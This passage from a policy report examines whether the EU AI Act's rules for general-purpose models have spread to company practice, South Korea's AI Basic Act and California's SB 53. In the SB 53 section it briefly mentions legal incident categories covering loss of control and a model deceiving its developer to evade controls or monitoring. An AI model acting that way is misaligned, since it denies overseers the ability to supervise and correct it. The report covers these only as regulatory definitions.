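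The reasons companies gave for signing the Code mostly concerned Europe. In July 2025, OpenAI cited its partnerships with European businesses and continuity as the rules took effect, and added that signing reinforced its existing safety measures. Anthropic wrote that the Code advanced values it had long championed, and that AI could add more than a trillion euros a year to the EU economy by the mid-2030s. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters that the company would probably sign and that it welcomed the AI Office's direct engagement with industry (republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre). *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. It also reported that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

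xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the Safety and Security chapter. When it announced this in July 2025, it said that it supported AI safety but considered the copyright provisions an overreach and other parts of the Act and the Code harmful to innovation.

Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. Kroet (2025) quotes Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, as saying that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". Kaplan complained that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. Meta is still missing from the Commission's later list of signatories. However, De Biase (2026) reported in August 2026, in *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti*, that Meta had accepted a separate EU code on marking AI-generated content.

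These decisions determine how each company will prove compliance in Europe. To learn what a company does for releases elsewhere, one has to look at its safety policies and products.

### Safety frameworks that cover every release

The large American developers were testing their models for dangerous capabilities before the Code existed. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework the same year. Both are safety frameworks, which are written policies on how a developer identifies, tests for and limits severe risks from its models. The Code's drafters drew on such frameworks. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) matches existing company practices to the Code's safety measures.

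A company that tests its models for every market may therefore just be continuing what it already did. Even Meta has a safety framework. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, compared company policies with the Code in *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), which lists a version of Meta's framework dated 14 July 2025, four days before Meta announced that it would not sign the Code.

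EU influence is easier to see in what companies added after the Code appeared. The Code names four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over the model; and harmful manipulation. The first three were already standard in the industry, but manipulation was less so. OpenAI had tracked persuasion as a risk in 2023 but dropped it from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025.

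A year later, OpenAI (2026) brought the risk back in a second framework, announced on 28 May 2026 to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers all four of the Code's risks. It serves as both the public summary of the safety framework that the Code requires and the framework that SB 53, a California law for developers of the most advanced models, requires.

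Anthropic's policy changed in a similar way. In December 2025 the company published a Frontier Compliance Framework, which it presented as meeting SB 53, and did not include manipulation in its description of the risks covered. By July 2026 it described the framework as covering harmful manipulation "for our frontier models", and as serving SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements". The Code is the most likely reason for the addition, since Anthropic had considered the earlier version sufficient for California, although it does not name the Code there.

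Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also includes harmful manipulation. Google requires an assessment before the first external deployment of a new frontier model, except for low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers, and sets no geographical limit. In its note on sources, Google credits the British government, other developers, an industry body and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, but not the EU. Some of the wording still resembles the EU's. Google writes of "high-impact capabilities", nearly the Act's phrase, and reassesses a new version of a model if added capabilities could "materially undermine" the case for accepting the risk. OpenAI uses almost the same test for updating its model reports, specifically for models subject to the EU Act. Google therefore probably took some of its procedure from the Code and applied it to every release, but the wording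 alone cannot prove it.

In OpenAI's case, these commitments have so far added little for people outside Europe. OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and has not defined risk tiers for it, though it estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three risks. It expects monitoring after release to work better than testing beforehand, but does not say whether that monitoring is the same in every country.

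OpenAI's framework applies to any externally deployed model that meets either the Californian or the European definition. As written, a model that OpenAI released only in the United States would go through the same process, including the part on manipulation, which California does not appear to require. That would extend an EU rule beyond the EU. But the company's leading models are also sold in Europe, and there is no public example of OpenAI applying the process to a model that it kept out of the EU.

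Elsewhere in the same document, OpenAI separates its legal responsibilities in the EU from those in California. Its Irish subsidiary is the legal provider of its systemic-risk models in the EU, and the subsidiary's board oversees systemic risk "for EU purposes". An American company, OpenAI OpCo, is responsible for compliance with California's law. OpenAI handles all safety incidents through one internal plan, then checks which laws require a report and to whom. This is roughly what one would expect given the cost of differentiation, since the company shares the expensive work of risk management across markets and separates the legal duties at the end, which costs little.

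### Training summaries and customer documents

Outsiders can at least check whether a developer has published its training summary. In March 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz reported on a search for these summaries in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*. They built a grading scheme and applied it to five published summaries. Four passed, including those for Hugging Face's SmolLM and the Swiss AI project's Apertus, which got top marks throughout. The summary for Microsoft's Phi model failed.

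Blankvoort and colleagues found no training data summary from OpenAI, Google or xAI. Some companies had included a paragraph or two about training data in their other documentation, which the researchers thought fell far short of what the law requires. They suspected that developers were taking advantage of the year in which the Commission could not yet punish anyone. They also argued that cost was a poor excuse, since small teams had produced summaries.

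Some of the gaps may have a more innocent explanation, since a recent release can legally count as an older model, and developers have until August 2027 to bring older models into compliance. But this exception cannot cover a model from a new training run, so it becomes a weaker defence with each new generation.

Once the Commission could enforce the rules, it began asking about the missing summaries. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a post on the Spanish trade blog TIC's en la Web, reports that the first information requests went to more than thirty recipients. According to the blog, the questions on copyright and transparency were aimed especially at providers that had neither joined the AI Office's voluntary talks nor published a summary. On 31 July 2026, OpenAI had published a statement on its compliance with EU rules, *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026),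 which covers safety, security and the marking of AI content at some length but does not mention copyright or training summaries.

The missing summaries matter more for the Brussels effect than the good ones, because a developer that doesn't publish a summary for Europe has no European practice to extend elsewhere. The good summaries are not clear cases of a Brussels effect either. Apertus, for example, comes from Switzerland, which is outside the EU, but Europeans can download it, so the Act applies to its developers directly.

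The documents for business customers would be a better test, because a developer could easily reserve them for Europe. In its July statement, OpenAI offers customers model documentation, system cards (public reports on a model's abilities and risks) and guidance to help them prepare for the Act. System cards are available to everyone, but OpenAI was publishing them before the EU duties applied. No public evidence shows a developer giving customers in America or Asia a document it wrote only because Article 53 required it. Such evidence would be hard to find even if the practice were common, because companies often share these documents privately.

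### Watermarks on Claude's output

The clearest case of a company extending an EU rule beyond Europe concerns Article 50 of the Act. That article requires providers of AI systems that generate content to mark their output so that software can recognise it as artificial. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026 and is separate from the duties for general-purpose models in Articles 53 and 55.

Anthropic signed the code of practice for Article 50 and began marking what its Claude models produce. The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide* describes how Claude embeds an imperceptible watermark in text, which survives copying and light editing, and attaches signed information about origin to image files. Anthropic states that the marks apply "wherever Claude is offered, worldwide". Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports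 that the company introduced the marks to comply with the EU rules.

A Californian law on AI transparency that took effect in the same week may help to explain the marks on Claude's images. It cannot explain the watermark in Claude's text, because the law covers images, video and audio but not text, according to the American law firm Barnes & Thornburg.

This comes close to a textbook de facto effect, because an EU rule caused the change and Anthropic could presumably have switched the watermark on only for European users. But marking everything may be the safest way to obey the law in Europe. The Act also covers foreign providers when people in the EU use their product's output, according to *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times. Anthropic can't know in advance whether a press release that Claude drafts in Chicago will end up in Berlin.

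Other developers have been less definite about applying the rules outside the EU. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the same code, each as a provider. OpenAI adopted Google's invisible watermark for its images in May 2026, before the duty applied, and said it would expand its later work on text as standards matured.

### Products changed or withheld only in Europe

Companies also respond to EU rules by offering Europeans a different product or none. In 2023 Google launched its chatbot Bard in Europe months later than in the United States, after the Irish privacy regulator raised questions. In 2024 Meta released Llama 3.2 under a licence that gave people living in the EU and companies based there no rights to its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. Europeans could still use products that other companies had built with those models.

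Both episodes show that a developer can treat Europe separately, even with an openly released model. But they provide little evidence of how developers respond to the model rules, which did not apply until August 2025. The obstacle for Bard was privacy law, and Meta's complaint in 2024 was mainly about the rules on using Europeans' data for training.

When a chatbot or feature differs in Europe, the AI Act is only one of several possible causes, because other EU laws also produce such differences. In November 2026 Meta agreed to let EU users of Facebook and Instagram report illegal content in two clicks, settling a case under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Stanciuc (2026), in *Meta avoids EU fine with two-click content reporting*, describes the change as one for EU users, though a reporting button is especially easy to limit to one region. The Commission also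 intervenes in AI products without using the AI Act. In June 2026 it ordered Meta to keep WhatsApp open to rival AI chatbots, free of charge, until the Commission finished an investigation, according to AFP's *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free* (2026).

There is no well-documented case yet of a developer delaying or withholding a model in Europe because of Articles 53 or 55. That could change now that the duties are enforceable. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) notes that the Commission can restrict a model's access to the EU market. If it did, the developer would have to choose between changing the model for everyone and leaving Europeans without it.

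### The Thomson Reuters Foundation study

The most widely quoted evidence for a Brussels effect among companies is a July 2026 study by the Thomson Reuters Foundation, the media company's charitable arm. The study analysed more than 100,000 data points on how 2,973 companies around the world govern their use of AI. Hajdari reports in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* that only 13 percent of the companies had a formal AI governance framework, and that 53 percent of those cited the EU AI Act. Of the companies citing the Act, 47 percent had their headquarters outside the EU.

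Each percentage is a share of the group before it, not of the whole sample, though the last figure led to headlines about "nearly half" of companies. About 386 of the 2,973 companies (13 percent) had a framework. About 205 of these cited the Act, and about 96 of those were based outside the EU, or roughly 3 percent of the sample. About 34 of the 96 (35 percent) were American. The Foundation itself described the effect as visible but "not yet broad-based".

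The Act may already bind many of these 96 companies, so their references to it do not show that they follow it voluntarily. Hajdari's article opens by saying that nearly half the citing companies have no legal obligation to follow the Act, but later explains that the Act binds companies outside the EU if people use their AI systems in the EU. The data suggest that many of the 96 do business in Europe. The study attributes much of the North American interest to technology and healthcare firms with a large EU presence, and another 24 percent of the non-EU group came from European countries outside the EU, such as Britain, Switzerland and Norway. To find a Brussels effect, the researchers would have to remove every company that the Act already binds, or show that the bound companies follow it in places where it does not apply.

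Citing the Act also doesn't show that a company follows it. A company may mention the Act because its lawyers are watching it, it sees the Act as a business risk, or investors expect to read about it. Companies' own AI policies can also be weak in practice. Only 12.4 percent of the companies required a person to review individual AI decisions, and nearly half of those had not worked out how to do it. The 2019 thesis on the GDPR had stronger evidence because it checked which privacy rights websites actually offered American users.

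The study also provides little evidence about general-purpose models. Most of the companies in a sample this large use AI or build products with it, and very few train models that Articles 53 and 55 would cover. The researchers mentioned that Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and xAI had aligned themselves with parts of the Code of Practice, but they attributed this to the companies' wish to keep their access to the European market, which makes it ordinary compliance. The Brussels Times article presents the same figures as a sign that the Act may be on course to become the global default, on the grounds that running separate governance systems would be complex and risky. This may be right, but the argument restates Bradford's theory, and the figures do not test it.

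### The forecasts about companies

The first forecast, that the EU's model rules would lead some developers to follow them outside the EU, has not yet come true. Harmful manipulation comes closest, because OpenAI and Anthropic appear to have added it to their policies because of the Code, and those policies cover frontier models in all regions. That meets Siegmann and Anderljung's broad definition of a de facto effect, in a small way. It doesn't meet the stricter test, which requires conduct that a company could have confined to Europe, because one assessment serves every market in which the model is sold. Claude's text watermark fits that test much better, but a different part of the Act requires it.

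The second forecast was that documentation, risk management and cybersecurity practices would spread most readily outside the EU. It is right about risk management at most. No public evidence shows that customer documentation has spread because of the Act. Developers protect their model weights everywhere, but they already had strong commercial reasons to do so, and OpenAI describes its security programme in terms of international standards such as ISO 27001.

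Both verdicts are based on a short record, and the industry keeps many of the relevant documents private. A training summary for a model that its developer does not sell in Europe would be strong evidence for the first forecast, as would a contract that explicitly gives an Asian or American customer the Article 53 documents.

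## South Korea's framework act

South Korea is the country most likely to have copied the EU's AI rules. On 26 December 2024, its National Assembly passed a general law on AI, commonly called the AI Basic Act, which merged 19 bills from government and opposition members. It was the second such law in the world after the EU's, according to *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024), a note by the law firm Shin & Kim. The law took effect on 22 January 2026, along with an enforcement decree that fills in the details.

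Siegmann and Anderljung expected copying mainly in places that need to stay compatible with the EU and have no large AI companies to object. South Korea fits this description only in part, because its government is trying to build a strong AI industry at home. Much of the act promotes that industry. The Korea Legislation Research Institute's translation (KLRI 2026) lists articles on data centres, training data, start-ups and skilled workers. According to *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Lee 2026), Korean lawmakers like to point out that 80 to 90 percent of the act concerns promotion rather than restriction.

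The act states companies' duties briefly, and the decree sets the thresholds. Notices from the Ministry of Science and ICT set binding procedures, and non-binding guidelines give methods and examples. The ministry published its first drafts of this package on 8 September 2025, according to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*.

### High-impact uses and generated content

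The largest of the act's three sets of duties concerns "high-impact" AI, the Korean counterpart of the EU's high-risk uses. CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, lists ten areas: energy, drinking water, health care, medical devices, nuclear facilities, biometric analysis in criminal investigations, decisions such as hiring and lending, transport, public services, and the assessment of pupils. The government can add more by decree.

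A system in one of these areas counts as high-impact only if it could also seriously affect someone's life, safety or fundamental rights. A lawyer's column, 정 (2026), in *[AI & LAW] '고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름*, illustrates this with hiring. Software that corrects typing errors in CVs would not count, but software that ranks applicants could. This holds even if a manager formally makes the decision, because a manager who simply accepts the ranking adds little to the decision.

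Companies must judge whether a system is high-impact before they offer it, and can ask the ministry if they are unsure. If the system is high-impact, they must have a risk management plan, explain the system's results, protect users, provide human supervision and keep documentation. Andrew Eichen, writing for the privacy association IAPP, points out that the EU places most such duties on the provider, while South Korea divides them between the developer and the business that uses the AI to serve customers. Companies must also "make efforts" to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights.

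The second set of duties, on transparency, requires a business that offers generative or high-impact AI to tell users in advance that they are dealing with AI, and to label generated content. Deepfakes need a noticeable label, but an invisible watermark is enough for other content if the user also gets one readable notice. These duties fall on the business serving the user, whereas Article 50 of the EU's Act requires the provider of the generating system to mark its output.

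### Safety duties for high-performance models

Article 32 contains the third set of duties, and it is the only part of the act that resembles the EU's rules for systemic-risk models. It covers "high-performance" AI that meets three conditions at once, which an industry association lists in its comments on the ministry's draft safety notice, BSA's *「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안에 관한 의견서* (2026):

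- Training used at least 10^26 operations in total.
- The AI uses state-of-the-art technology.
- It could have a broad and serious effect on human life, physical safety and fundamental rights.

South Korea's threshold is ten times the EU's and matches the one in a 2023 American executive order. The ten thousand chips that would pass the European threshold in under twelve days would need about 116 days to pass the Korean one. Eichen and Lee both describe the Korean figure as operations per second, but it is a total number of operations, like the European one.

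The other two conditions narrow the Korean test further, because a model must meet them as well as pass the threshold. A model that passes the EU's threshold belongs to the top tier unless its provider proves otherwise.

The draft notice counts all computation connected with training, including data preparation and fine-tuning (further training of a finished model for a particular purpose). Developers may leave out operations that did not really improve performance. The 2025 draft guidelines offered three ways to calculate the total: a theoretical estimate, a statistical estimate, or hardware logs.

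The duties normally fall on the developer that trained the model, but a company that substantially modifies it can become responsible for them. Eichen's examples include retraining at least a third of a model's parameters and changing its architecture. BSA, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, objects to how this could work. If a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and a customer adds 2 × 10^25 in fine-tuning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26. If the other conditions hold, the customer must then meet every duty under Article 32, including assessing risks from the original training, which it knows little about, while the original developer has no duties under the article.

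Once a model is covered, its developer has to take these steps, which Eichen describes from the decree and guidelines:

1. **Identify the risks.** The developer looks for systemic risks, errors, bias, security weaknesses and possible misuse, using research, past incidents and adversarial testing. It documents the results and updates them every quarter.
2. **Assess them.** A group with varied expertise judges how severe, likely and manageable each risk is. The group must be independent of the development, business and marketing teams.
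3. **Reduce them.** The developer deals with the worst and likeliest risks first, gets approval at a level that depends on the risk, and then repeats the assessment to check that the measures worked.
4. **Prepare for incidents.** It defines what counts as a safety incident, monitors for early signs, appoints a response team and trains its staff. Examples of incidents include leaks of personal information and loss of control over the system.
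5. **Report to the ministry.** It submits documents on its risk management and incident response within three months of determining that the model is covered, and again within a month if a modification raises the risk or new risks emerge.

Incidents would have separate deadlines under a notice that was still a draft in August 2026, although Eichen presents them as settled. The developer would have to tell the ministry within 24 hours of learning of an incident, describe its first response within seven days and report the outcome within fifteen. BSA, an industry association, asked the ministry to postpone the notice and define an incident more clearly. The Korean constitution's fundamental rights include equality, privacy, free expression and property, and a company could not easily tell which violations it had to report.

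These deadlines do not follow the European ones. BSA cites the EU's rule for high-risk systems, which allows fifteen days for most serious incidents, ten if someone may have died and two for the most widespread harm. BSA asked the ministry to bring its deadlines closer to those of the EU and California. The Korean draft of September 2025 had allowed seven days after a serious incident, so the ministry's revision moved further from the European timetable.

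Foreign companies without a Korean office may also need a representative in South Korea. According to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide, they need one if they meet any of three thresholds: total annual revenue of 1 trillion won (about $662 million), annual revenue from AI services of 10 billion won (about $6.6 million), or an average of one million Korean users a day. This requirement covers all kinds of AI businesses, including those with no model near 10^26 operations. The EU's version applies to model providers of any size based outside the EU, except those that qualify for the open-source exemption.

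### No model known to be covered

When the act took effect, the government believed that no existing model, Korean or foreign, met the conditions of Article 32 (Jie, 2026, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*). No later announcement naming a covered model has come to light. The model rules have therefore probably applied to no developer so far, although that could change if one trained a large enough model.

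When the ministry published a revised draft decree in November 2025, civil society groups complained that its safety duties covered too little and called the regulation "virtually non-existent" (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2025). Industry representatives said the same decree would make Korean AI less competitive.

ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), a paper from an American technology think tank, objected instead that training compute does not reliably predict risk. It argued that the government should drop the threshold and let its AI safety institute test models already in use. If it did, the act would lose its clearest similarity to the EU's systemic-risk tier.

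### Bans, audits and fines

Unlike the EU's AI Act, the Korean act has no article on prohibited uses of AI, although other Korean laws punish some of the conduct that the EU prohibits, such as making sexual deepfakes.

The Korean act does not require an outside audit. The group that assesses a high-performance model has to be independent of the teams that build and sell it, but it can belong to the same company. The act provides for government support for verification and certification but requires neither. The EU's model rules don't impose a routine outside audit either, but the Commission can demand access to a model and evaluate it. The Korean ministry can request data, inspect companies and order them to correct violations.

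The largest difference is in the fines, which in Korea are capped at 30 million won, about $20,000. The law firm Cooley lists three grounds for a fine: failing to tell users about AI, failing to appoint a representative, and disobeying a corrective order or refusing an inspection. The ministry therefore could not fine a developer for neglecting its risk assessment under Article 32 unless the developer also ignored an order.

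Lee compares the maximum Korean fine with €35 million, the highest fine in the EU's Act. The maximum for model providers is lower, but its fixed amount of €15 million is still more than 800 times the Korean maximum at Lee's exchange rates.

The ministry also promised a grace period of at least one year. Until 22 January 2027 at the earliest, it will generally not investigate or fine companies, except for serious harm such as loss of life or human rights violations. It may extend this period depending on market conditions and international standards. The duties already apply, and Eichen notes that the ministry can still issue corrective orders.

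The EU's example may have encouraged this leniency. Businesses had asked for more time, and one lawmaker had proposed waiting until January 2029. Lee writes that the government decided on a grace period partly because the EU's Act had also run into delays, despite its longer timetable. If so, South Korea was watching the EU closely.

### Changes and complaints in 2026

The National Assembly passed the first amendments in December 2025, before the act took effect, and their remaining parts came into force on 21 July 2026. The amendments did little to change companies' duties. They direct public bodies to consider AI products first when buying and provide support for people who have difficulty using AI, as 이데일리's *AI기본법 시행 반년…'세계 두 번째' 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026) reports. The draft decree for these changes included job seekers, farmers and employees of small firms outside the capital region in this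 group, according to Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026).

On 3 August, Kim Sung-won of the People Power Party and nine colleagues in the Assembly proposed going further by letting the state designate and manage models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety. *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026) reports their view that current law deals with high-impact AI in general terms and lacks proper safety management for high-risk models. This complaint is surprising because Article 32 of the law exists for roughly that purpose.

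The power to designate models would bring South Korea closer to the EU, where the Commission can place a model in the top tier even if it falls below the compute threshold. But the sponsors said their bill was needed to protect critical infrastructure and the public from cyber threats, and a government with those concerns could propose the same power without copying the EU.

Their bill was one of nine amendment bills introduced between 22 June and 3 August. Another, from Ahn Cheol-soo, would require developers to mark generated content in machine-readable form and make the businesses that use their models responsible for visible labels. This would bring Korea's division of responsibilities closer to the EU's.

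By November, Assembly members had proposed 477 bills mentioning AI in about 29 months, compared with 170 in the whole previous four-year term, according to 김 (2026), in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*. To slow the flow of new laws, the government's National AI Strategy Committee decided on 6 November that ministries should amend the framework act and other existing laws before writing new ones. It exempted defence and national security, which the framework act does not cover. For companies, it wants to clarify existing rules rather than add duties, unless AI misuse creates a real danger that current law cannot handle.

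Companies have mostly asked for clarity. *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (조, 2026) reports that the ministry's help desk had received 461 online queries by late September, 212 of them about the transparency duties. The ministry was by then revising its guidelines to make the test for high-impact AI more concrete, according to 서울신문's *[단독] 생명·안전 침해 땐 'AI 책임' 부과… "한국, 속도 늦출 여유 없다* (2026).

One dispute concerns AI that a company uses only internally. *사내용 AI까지 규제?* (박, 2026) reports that business groups object to treating it like AI that customers use. In *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026), the lawyer Kang Ji-won warns that internal AI could escape regulation. Kang gives the example of a bank that screens loan applications with software it built itself. The bank could argue that it provides customers with loans, not AI, and so has no duties under the act. Applicants might then never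 learn that AI had screened their applications. Kang also asks whether the high-impact rules cover insurance pricing and automated investing.

According to BSA, neither the act nor the draft notice makes clear whether Article 32 applies to models or to the systems that companies build from them. The ministry set up a working group in March 2026 to improve the act. BSA, which takes part, expects the group to consider this question and whether compute is still the right test.

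### Seoul's claim to be first

The EU adopted legal safety duties for frontier AI before South Korea did, although Korean officials described theirs as a world first. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, nearly five months before the Korean vote. Its duties for systemic-risk models applied from 2 August 2025, almost six months before Article 32 of the Korean act did.

The claim holds only if "country" excludes the EU. Comparing enforcement does not strengthen it. The Commission could not punish model providers until August 2026, but the Korean ministry had also promised not to investigate or fine companies during that time.

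Jie's report contrasts South Korea's technical thresholds with the EU's focus on particular uses, but it leaves out the EU's own compute threshold. Slides by South Korea's AI safety institute (Korea AISI, 2025) do include the EU's systemic-risk tier and name GPT-4 and Gemini as examples, although they give the threshold as 10^26 operations instead of 10^25.

Kim Kyeong-man, the deputy minister responsible for AI policy, told reporters that the government was not boasting about being first and was working from "the most basic level of global consensus". Kim was acknowledging foreign influence, but did not single out the EU.

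### Evidence of European influence

Korean officials clearly consulted the EU's Act when they wrote the detailed rules. According to Baker Botts, the drafts of September 2025 expressly matched their duties to the EU's Act, to a risk management framework from the American standards agency NIST, and to South Korea's own technical standards. Eichen adds that a company can reuse the fundamental rights assessment it made for the EU to satisfy the Korean requirement. Both facts show an effort to keep the laws compatible. They are weaker evidence of such an effort in the act itself, because the Assembly passed it more than eight months before the drafts appeared.

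*한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계* (양, 2025) describes South Korea's framework act as a mixture of the European approach, which stresses fundamental rights, and the American approach, which promotes industry, with somewhat more weight on promoting industry. Before the act passed, *AI 안전을 위한 규제와 거버넌스* (김, 2024) cited the EU's AI Act as an example of the move from voluntary ethics to regulation.

In July 2026 South Korea's AI safety institute (인공지능안전연구소) published a Korean-language guide to the EU's Code of Practice, *EU 인공지능법 범용인공지능(GPAI) 실천강령(CoP) 한글 안내서 발간*. The guide is poor evidence that South Korea is copying the EU's rules, because Korean developers that sell models in Europe need to understand the Code anyway.

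No committee report or ministerial statement crediting the EU with Article 32 has been found, so the verdicts rest mainly on the content of the rules, which is much weaker evidence.

| Korean provision | Nearest EU rule | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for high-impact uses | Rules for high-risk uses | Copied, with changes |
| Notices and labels for generative AI | Article 50 | Undetermined |
| Threshold of 10^26 operations | Threshold of 10^25 operations | Parallel |
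| Risk and incident duties in Article 32 | Article 55 | Undetermined |
| Domestic representative | Representative in the EU | Parallel |
| No duties for ordinary general-purpose models | Article 53 | Rejected |
| No prohibited uses | Prohibited practices | Rejected |
| Fines capped at 30 million won | Fines linked to turnover | Rejected |

The evidence that South Korea copied the EU is strongest for high-impact uses. Both laws list hiring, credit, education, public services, utilities and police use of biometrics, and both provide for risk management, human oversight, documentation and an assessment of fundamental rights. This much overlap is unlikely to be a coincidence. Eichen names Colorado's AI law as another forerunner, so the EU may not have been the only source. The Korean drafters also changed a good deal, including who bears the duties and how a system qualifies as high-impact.

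The labelling rules may have come from the EU's example, from domestic concerns, or from both. Jie describes them as largely in line with the EU's, though narrower. But South Korea had its own reasons to act after fake images appeared in its elections and a scandal broke in 2024 over sexual deepfakes on Telegram. It had already passed separate laws against both.

The domestic representative requirement has a Korean precedent, so the drafters of the AI decree did not need a European model for it. Since 2019, South Korean data protection rules have required large foreign internet companies to appoint a local agent, with revenue and user thresholds the same size as the decree's.

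Korea's rejections matter most for the spread of the EU's model rules. Under Korean law, making a general-purpose model that falls below the threshold does not by itself trigger any of Article 53's four duties, such as technical documentation or a public training summary. These duties were already in EU law when the Assembly voted, but it adopted none of them as general duties for model developers.

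It is harder to judge whether Article 32 was copied from the EU rules. The EU rules came first, so Korea could have copied them, and the overall design is similar. In both, a compute threshold leads to risk assessment, mitigation and incident reporting. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 use one third as the cut-off for when a company that modifies a model becomes a provider, and the Korean guidelines use the same fraction, which hints at copying. But the Commission measures the computation used for the modification, while the Korean example concerns the share of parameters.

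Other details suggest that Article 32 has sources other than the EU's rules. It lacks the EU's two-week deadline for notifying the authorities, its reporting deadlines are different, and its threshold matches the American figure. Risk assessment and incident reporting are also common in other industries and appear in the NIST framework that the Korean drafts cite. A Korean legislator could have written most of the article from the American material alone.

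## California's SB 53 and the American laws that followed

Siegmann and Anderljung thought California was more likely than any other part of the United States to copy the EU. On 29 September 2025, eight weeks after the EU's duties for model providers began to apply, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (California Legislature, *California SB 53*, 2025). It was the first American law written for developers of frontier models, and it took effect in January 2026.

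### Which developers owe what

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic-risk models. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the law's duties apply only to large frontier developers, though summaries of the law sometimes merge the two tiers.

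The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) set out the duties in an analysis of 11 September 2025, two days before the final vote. Every frontier developer must:

- publish a short report with each new frontier model, giving its release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, and a way to contact the developer;
- report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, and tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury;
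- allow employees who work on such risks to report serious dangers or breaches of the law without retaliation;
- make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

A large frontier developer must also:

- write, publish and follow a safety framework, review it every year, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days;
- add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments to each release report, with the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part;
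- send the Office of Emergency Services regular summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments of the risks from using its models internally;
- run an anonymous internal channel for employees' warnings and give the person who raised a concern monthly updates.

The civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation also applies only to large developers. A start-up that trains a frontier model with investors' money has to report incidents, but it cannot be fined under that clause until its revenue passes $500 million.

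The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. The definition leaves out manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, which the EU's rules cover.

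SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it defines danger thresholds, tests for them, reduces risks and secures unreleased weights, and the state can fine it for breaking its own promises. The law sets no safety standard, so a developer with a weak framework could comply by publishing it and following it. By contrast, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act directly requires evaluation and risk mitigation.

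The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. The theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury, while the Commission treats the theft itself as a serious incident. Loss of control must also cause death or injury to count. The only type of incident that requires no actual harm is one in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, presented this reporting duty as a world first in his office's September 2025 press release, *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*.

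### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, had tried to pass a much stricter bill, SB 1047, the year before. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Before training a model, developers would have had to write a safety protocol and make sure they could shut the model down. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and outside auditors would have checked their compliance. A new state board would have overseen the rules and could have changed which models they covered. If a model caused death, injury or certain other harms, its developer could have been penalized up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train it, or up to 30 percent for a repeat offence.

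Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He argued that it focused on the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether anyone was using a model in a high-risk setting. He also wanted a law based on evidence about how AI was developing, and asked a group of academics to provide that evidence.

The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) on 17 June 2025. The group took no position on any bill. It recommended an approach it called "trust but verify", which included public information about safety practices, outside evaluation, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents. Much of its evidence came from American history. For example, it cited the tobacco industry's suppression of research on smoking as a reason to make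 AI companies disclose what they know about risks.

Until July 2025, SB 53 dealt with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster called CalCompute. On 9 July Wiener announced amendments that added safety duties for developers, and the Assembly's privacy committee then proposed more. *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (July 8, 2025)* (Bennett, 2025) describes a new duty to hire an outside auditor every year to check that the developer was following its own safety protocol. The duty would have started in 2030, to give the small AI auditing industry time to grow.

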